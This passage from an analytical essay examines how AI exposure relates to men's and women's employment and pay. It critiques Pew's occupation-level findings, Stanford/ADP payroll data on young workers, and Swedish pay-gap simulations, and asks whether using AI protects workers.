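Pew Research Center has compared these predictions with actual changes in employment. In *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to compare 2017–2019 with January 2023 to June 2026. According to *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), the center scored 480 occupations for exposure to AI on a scale from 0 to 3.5. Construction laborers score 0.70, bank tellers 1.64 and software developers 3.10.

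The table gives the estimated difference in employment growth for each extra point of exposure, or slightly more than the difference between construction laborers and bank tellers:

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, but no bachelor's degree | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |

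Neither figure for graduates is statistically significant, so the gender gap comes from people without degrees. Adkins (2026) explains in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* that men without degrees mostly work in less exposed jobs, such as truck driving and construction, so relatively few of them benefited from the growth in exposed jobs. Women without degrees are more likely to be secretaries, receptionists or customer service representatives.

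In Pew's model, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 17.8% for men and 0.5% for women. In the least exposed occupations, it fell by 4.9% for men and barely changed for women. In the U.S. job market as a whole, women account for nearly all of the recent employment growth, according to *Women hold more U.S. jobs than men* (Arshad, 2026).

Pew does not claim that AI caused the pattern, and there are good reasons to doubt that it caused most of it. Pew compared men and women within the same occupation. If AI were simply taking over receptionists' work, male receptionists should have lost work too, but men's employment grew faster in exposed occupations.

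The comparison also includes changes from before ChatGPT. Pew left out the data for 2020 to 2022, but what happened in those years still affects the later figures. If a bank closed a branch in 2020 because its customers had moved online, the lost teller jobs would lower employment in 2023.

The growth in men's employment may look large partly because few men held some of these jobs at the start. If an occupation employs 90 women and 10 men and then adds five of each, men's employment grows by 50% and women's by about 6%. Men and women gradually moving into each other's traditional jobs could produce much of Pew's result. It would also help explain why women's employment held up better than men's in the least exposed occupations, many of which employ mostly men.

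Rising education could explain part of the decline among women without degrees. When a secretary without a degree retires and a graduate replaces her, employment falls in one education group and rises in another, but no job disappears. This may be why the figure for all women is close to zero even though the figures for both groups without degrees are strongly negative.

A better test would follow men's and women's employment in the same occupations year by year. If the gap began to widen only after 2022, and widened most where employers had adopted AI, the case for AI as a cause would be much stronger.

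### Young workers in payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied employment since ChatGPT's release, using ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. They found no widespread job losses from AI. But by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. Older workers had no comparable shortfall. The shortfall among young workers came mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

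Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, reports the annual change in employment for young women and men since late 2022:

| Occupations | Women aged 22–25 | Men aged 22–25 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | +1.3% | +2.7% | 1.4 |
| Most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 |

Young women's employment grew more slowly than young men's even in jobs that AI hardly affects, and the gap was only slightly wider in the jobs most exposed to AI. The researchers conclude that the gap is not noticeably linked to exposure.

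Women were also more likely to work in exposed occupations, with about 65% in the two most exposed fifths, compared with 51% of men. Lichtenberg writes that this job mix explains most of the gap in employment growth, but it probably does not. If the extra 14.5% of women moved from the most exposed jobs to the least exposed, and growth for that group rose from −4.5% to 1.3%, women's overall growth would increase by only about 0.8 points a year (0.145 × 5.8). That is less than the gap between men and women at either end of the exposure scale, so most of the difference probably arises among people in similarly exposed jobs.

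The payroll results seem to conflict with Pew's finding of a gap that widened steadily with exposure, but the two sources cover different people and periods. Pew included workers of all ages, and its gap was concentrated among those without degrees. Pew's comparison also started from 2017–2019. If much of the change happened before ChatGPT came out, the payroll comparison, which starts in late 2022, would miss it.

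The payroll data also have problems. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the shortfall for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed, halved from 18 points to 9. From 2022 to 2024, this shortfall was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, and the survey figure could be due to chance. The two sources disagree most about education, health and public administration, which employ many women, so the payroll data could be especially misleading about young women.

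### What job mix could do to the pay gap

AI could also change what exposed jobs pay. In *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality*, Tåg and colleagues estimate how this would affect the gender pay gap in Sweden. They use wage data from 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, for about 2.5 million people. On an exposure scale from 0 to 1, women's jobs average 0.548 and men's 0.448. This difference of 0.10 shrinks to less than 0.04 when comparing men and women with similar education and experience in the same industries and firms.

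Jobs exposed to AI paid well in 2021. Women earned 8.7% less than men overall, but about 15% less than men in equally exposed jobs. Women's work in exposed occupations therefore helped keep the overall pay gap down. Women would lose some of that advantage if AI lowered pay in those occupations.

Tåg and colleagues assume that AI changes pay by 3% a year for five years in the most exposed occupation, or about 16% in total, and by proportionally less in others. They then rank occupations by complementarity. Pay falls in occupations below a chosen cut-off and rises in those above it:

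| Occupations in which AI lowers pay | Change in the gender pay gap |
|---|---|
| None | 17% smaller |
| The 10% with the lowest complementarity | 2% smaller |
| The 50% with the lowest complementarity | 7% larger |
| All | 20% larger |

A rough calculation reproduces the results at both ends. Women's exposure is 0.10 higher than men's, and multiplying that by 16% gives 1.6 percentage points, a little under a fifth of the 8.7% gap. A change from 8.7% to about 7% or 10.5% would be large for a single technology, but the estimate depends on an assumed change in pay that nobody has observed.

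Pay cuts in only the bottom tenth of occupations would remove most of the benefit to women, probably because women hold a large share of those jobs. The pay gap widens at most of the cut-offs that Tåg and colleagues tried, but this doesn't make a wider gap more likely than a narrower one, because they chose the cut-offs at even intervals and the data don't show which is closest to the truth.

The simulation keeps everyone in their 2021 job. In one version, AI also reduces working hours in occupations where it lowers pay, and the earnings gap widens by about 9% with the middle cut-off. No version includes job losses, which could make the pay gap look smaller. Suppose 80 women earn $40,000 and 20 earn $25,000, for an average of $37,000. If ten of the lower-paid women lose their jobs, the average among those still employed rises to about $38,300, which is closer to men's average even though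 women are worse off.

### Does using AI protect a worker in an exposed job?

Whether learning to use AI helps workers keep their jobs depends on how employers make cuts. A company that needs fewer analysts might keep the most productive ones, which could favor those who use AI. But a company that replaces its reception desk with an automated system has no reason to keep a receptionist who is good at using ChatGPT.

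Even if employers dismissed only non-users, women's share of the job losses would depend much more on their share of the jobs in an occupation than on the gender gap in AI use. Suppose an occupation has 50 men and 50 women, about 40% of the men and 35% of the women use AI, and employers cut 20 jobs. If employers choose at random, men and women each lose 10 jobs on average. If they choose only among non-users, women lose 10.4 and men 9.6. In an occupation with 90 women and 10 men, women lose about 18 of the 20 jobs either way.

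By the same calculation, men's greater use of AI is unlikely to explain Pew's results. Among Americans with no more than a high school diploma, the difference between men's and women's employment growth widened by about 18 percentage points for each point of exposure. A gap of around 5 points in AI use could produce only a small part of that.

Widespread AI use could also put jobs at risk. If every clerk in a team of ten uses AI to finish a week's work in four days, the manager may decide that eight clerks are enough. Each clerk might still be safer using AI than being the only one who doesn't, but learning to use it would not have protected the team.

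The Danish pay records showed no detectable effect of chatbot use on hours, which suggests that using AI had neither noticeably protected nor harmed individual workers by the end of 2024. But Denmark had seen little sign of AI-related job losses by then, so there was little for AI use to protect workers from.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations rather than users and non-users. They used data from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, on whether people in each occupation mostly have Claude do tasks for them or use it for help. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed over whole tasks. It did not fall consistently where people mostly used Claude for help, and employment of workers over 40 tended to grow there. Workers can't necessarily choose the safer kind of use, because some tasks, such as transcribing a form, are easy to hand over completely.

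If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring less, most of the harm falls on people looking for work. A young woman seeking an administrative job doesn't yet have a position to protect by using AI well. AI skills might still help her compete for the remaining jobs, since they improved applicants' chances of an interview in the CV experiment, but if she got one, another applicant would miss out.

AI also creates jobs, and men are getting most of them. Adkins cites LinkedIn research in which women made up only 26% of Americans hired into AI occupations in 2025. Seo and Chung argue that because so few women work in AI, men largely decide which tasks to automate and how. Hiring more women might change those decisions, but companies would still have a financial incentive to automate clerical work.

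These possibilities call for different kinds of help. A course on using AI could benefit a 58-year-old secretary if her employer still needs secretaries. If it doesn't, she would benefit more from income support while she looks for work, or from training for a less exposed occupation.
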